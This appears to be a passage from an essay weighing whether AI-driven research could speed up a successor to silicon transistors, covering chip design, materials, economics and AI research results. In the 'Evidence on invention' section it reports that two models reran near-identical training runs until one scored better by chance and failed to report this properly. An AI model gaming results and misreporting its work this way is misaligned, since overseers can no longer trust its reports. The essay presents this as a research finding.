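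AI could also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them better. A chip takes months to make. At three months per manufacturing run, seven years of process integration allows 28 successive runs. Researchers who predicted results well enough to need only ten would finish in two and a half years. Laboratories could also test many variants in each run. But some discoveries, including the first transistor and Intel's method of straining silicon, came from results nobody had predicted. Better predictions would not necessarily have led researchers to run those experiments.

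### The sceptics' case

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI would bring a successor quickly. Sanders studied possible replacements for the transistor as a doctoral student and later worked at OpenAI. They put the chance that a superior computing technology is in large-scale use for advanced AI by 2043 at about 0.3%, the product of three estimates:

1. There is a 20% chance that by about 2035 somebody invents a device that factories can mass-produce and that beats the transistor on both cost and energy.
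2. If so, there is a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better, which they consider the least that could displace silicon quickly.
3. If it is, there is a 30% chance that manufacturers can scale it up within 5 to 15 years.

The second step has the largest effect on the result, which would be 6% without it. A tenfold advantage seems too strict a requirement for a device that existing factories can make, since MOS transistors overtook bipolar ones without one. Sanders's favourite, the tunnelling transistor, could also share silicon's manufacturing process. But in benchmarks the best tunnelling designs had only about a 2.6-fold advantage in energy multiplied by delay, so even a successful one might add little room for progress.

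The essay also relies on expert opinion. Sri Samavedam of imec told IEEE Spectrum that a device usually takes about 20 years to go from demonstration to manufacturing, so laboratories have probably already shown the transistor of 2047. Sayeef Salahuddin, an engineer at Berkeley, suspected that nobody had invented it yet. Both expected transistors to remain the main computing element. None of these forecasts assumed that AI would do most of the research, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that early AI researchers would face the same difficulties as people.

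They cite the lack of investment in alternatives as their clearest evidence. By April 2023, for example, the quantum computer maker D-Wave had lost 95% of its stock market value and was worth about $60 million. D-Wave's valuation turned out to be a poor indicator. By late 2025 it had risen to billions of dollars, although quantum computers had not replaced any ordinary processors.

Splitting Infinity argues more broadly that a good alternative to silicon would be "a trillion dollar bill that nobody has picked up", because many people have tried to replace silicon and success would be enormously valuable. The industry has considered and rejected X-ray lithography twice, for instance. Splitting Infinity still says that optical computing might eventually succeed, and it predicts at least 25 more years of progress in semiconductors.

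The strength of this argument depends on why each search ended. The fixed unit of magnetic flux limited IBM's Josephson memory and will limit any later team's, however capable the team. Gallium arsenide failed partly because silicon kept improving, so its failure is weaker evidence of how it would compete if silicon had stalled. The searches were also uneven, since IBM spent far more on X-ray lithography than on Josephson circuits.

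### AI in chip design

AI's record in hardware research is strongest in designing circuits from existing transistors. In 2021 Google researchers reported that an AI system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, found that older methods usually did better. Google replied that Kahng's team had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had given it far less computing power. Splitting Infinity notes that Google credits the system with 6.2% shorter wires on one of its AI chips, but found little information about how much this improved performance.

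By 2026 AI was contributing to more of the design process. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom got Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, to tape-out (the point at which a finished design goes to the factory) in nine months, while Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) gives 18 to 24 months as the usual design cycle. Tom's Hardware cautioned that it was unclear how extensively the companies had used AI. OpenAI says AI helped optimise the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power on the chip. In November 2026 OpenAI also reported that its models had improved the designs of several simple processors.

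*OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a gain of up to 14% in power, performance and area, and a year of development completed in less than five months. A 14% gain is about a fifth of a doubling, similar to the density gain from TSMC's N2 process.

A startup has made a larger claim, that its AI agents designed a new processor architecture called Frostbite. According to Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as an in-order core, a simple processor that carries out instructions in sequence. On 15 programs that AI had not tuned for Frostbite, it did 3.83 times as much. These results come from tests before manufacture and compare Frostbite with a simple processor, so they do not show that it is better than the best chips on sale.

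Agents still fail most complete chip design tasks. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) gave six agents 33 tasks that ran from a written specification to a physical layout. Only 25% of the digital designs and 35% of the analog ones met the requirements. The agents often lost earlier gains or failed to fix faults that tests had found. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best score on another benchmark was 16.6%, from an agent that used Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

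Splitting Infinity objects that AI faces a permanent limit in chip layout because arranging and wiring a chip is NP-hard, meaning that no known method quickly finds the best answer in every case. This does not rule out large gains, because engineers only need a better layout than the last one. A stronger objection is that such gains are hard to repeat. Once a layout is close to the best possible, more design work achieves little until the transistor itself improves.

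### AI in materials and devices

A new paradigm would depend more on materials and devices, where AI's results are more disputed. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined some of the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

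Also in 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reanalysed the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The laboratory still showed that robots can run some experiments quickly, which matters a great deal in the timeline above. But mixing and heating powders is much easier than making a transistor, and a new compound is useful in a chip only if it also forms clean films and survives the other manufacturing steps.

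In 2024, a group under Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University used AI to design the metal structures that guide radio signals in wireless chips. The AI produced designs in hours that would have taken experts weeks, and some had shapes that people struggle to understand. The physics of these structures is well known, so a computer can predict how a design will behave. Nobody can yet predict the behaviour of an untried switch as reliably, because it depends on defects and surfaces that appear only when somebody makes the switch.

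### Evidence on invention

AI has already found ideas that people missed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

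These proofs weaken the argument that someone would already have found a successor to silicon if one could be found. Mathematicians had wanted to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and it carried a million-dollar prize. But physics may not allow a much better switch, and finding out takes experiments. The fluid-flow agents needed no laboratory and finished in about a twenty-fifth of the time that a single three-month manufacturing run takes.

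Research on AI itself is a closer comparison because it requires experiments, although these run on computers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had not seen that method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after allowing for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 found nothing useful.

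Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and neither reported this properly. Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it, so the difficulty was in carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

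*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar distinction. Agents make progress when success is easy to verify, but in most research it isn't. In each of two case studies, agents had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Device research is harder to verify than either mathematics or AI training. A computer can check a proof in hours, and researchers can repeat a training run at modest cost, but an exaggerated claim about a transistor could waste months of a process team's factory time. The evidence from mathematics is therefore good reason to expect AI to speed up the theory behind new devices, but much weaker reason to expect it to speed up the rest of device research.

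### Whether cheap research would revive shelved rivals

Cheaper research would help most where a rival to silicon failed for lack of effort. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare technological progress to climbing a ladder. Silicon's makers sold chips at every rung and used the income to reach the next one. A rival's makers could not do this on the lower rungs, because nobody now buys expensive, poor transistors, so investors would have to pay for the whole climb.

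AI would reduce only part of that bill. IBM's Josephson project cost about $250 million in 2016 dollars. If thinking made up 60% of the cost and AI did it for free, the project would still have cost $100 million. The $150 million saved is much less than the cost of a modern factory, which is around $20 billion. Under Wright's law, the first chips from a new technology may also sell at a loss for years.

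The saving across the whole industry could be far larger. Huxiu puts the yearly labour cost of chip design at more than $80 billion. Saving a tenth of that would free $8 billion a year, enough for about 30 projects the size of IBM's. Chipmakers would still need a reason to spend the money on alternatives to silicon instead of on silicon itself.

Adiabatic CMOS is probably the shelved idea that would gain most from automated research. Existing factories can make it, and two of its main obstacles, complicated circuits and a lack of design tools, are the kind of work that AI already does. Its chips would still be slow and, at present prices, not worth buying. Gallium arsenide would gain less because it needs a good insulator, which researchers would have to find and test in the laboratory. Josephson memory would gain least because research cannot shrink the unit of magnetic flux.

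A rival could also begin with chips made only for AI, which would need just one product line and one set of software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this the most plausible route, but thought such a narrow product would never reach the scale needed to cut costs. That objection has weakened since 2023 because AI chips alone have become an enormous market.

AI companies would probably still direct automated researchers at silicon first. Forethought expects them to start with whatever improves AI soonest and turn to slower projects as the quick gains run out. But the experiments and factory for a successor to silicon take longest, so they need to start first. Unless somebody pays for them while silicon is still improving, they will begin only after silicon has started to stall.
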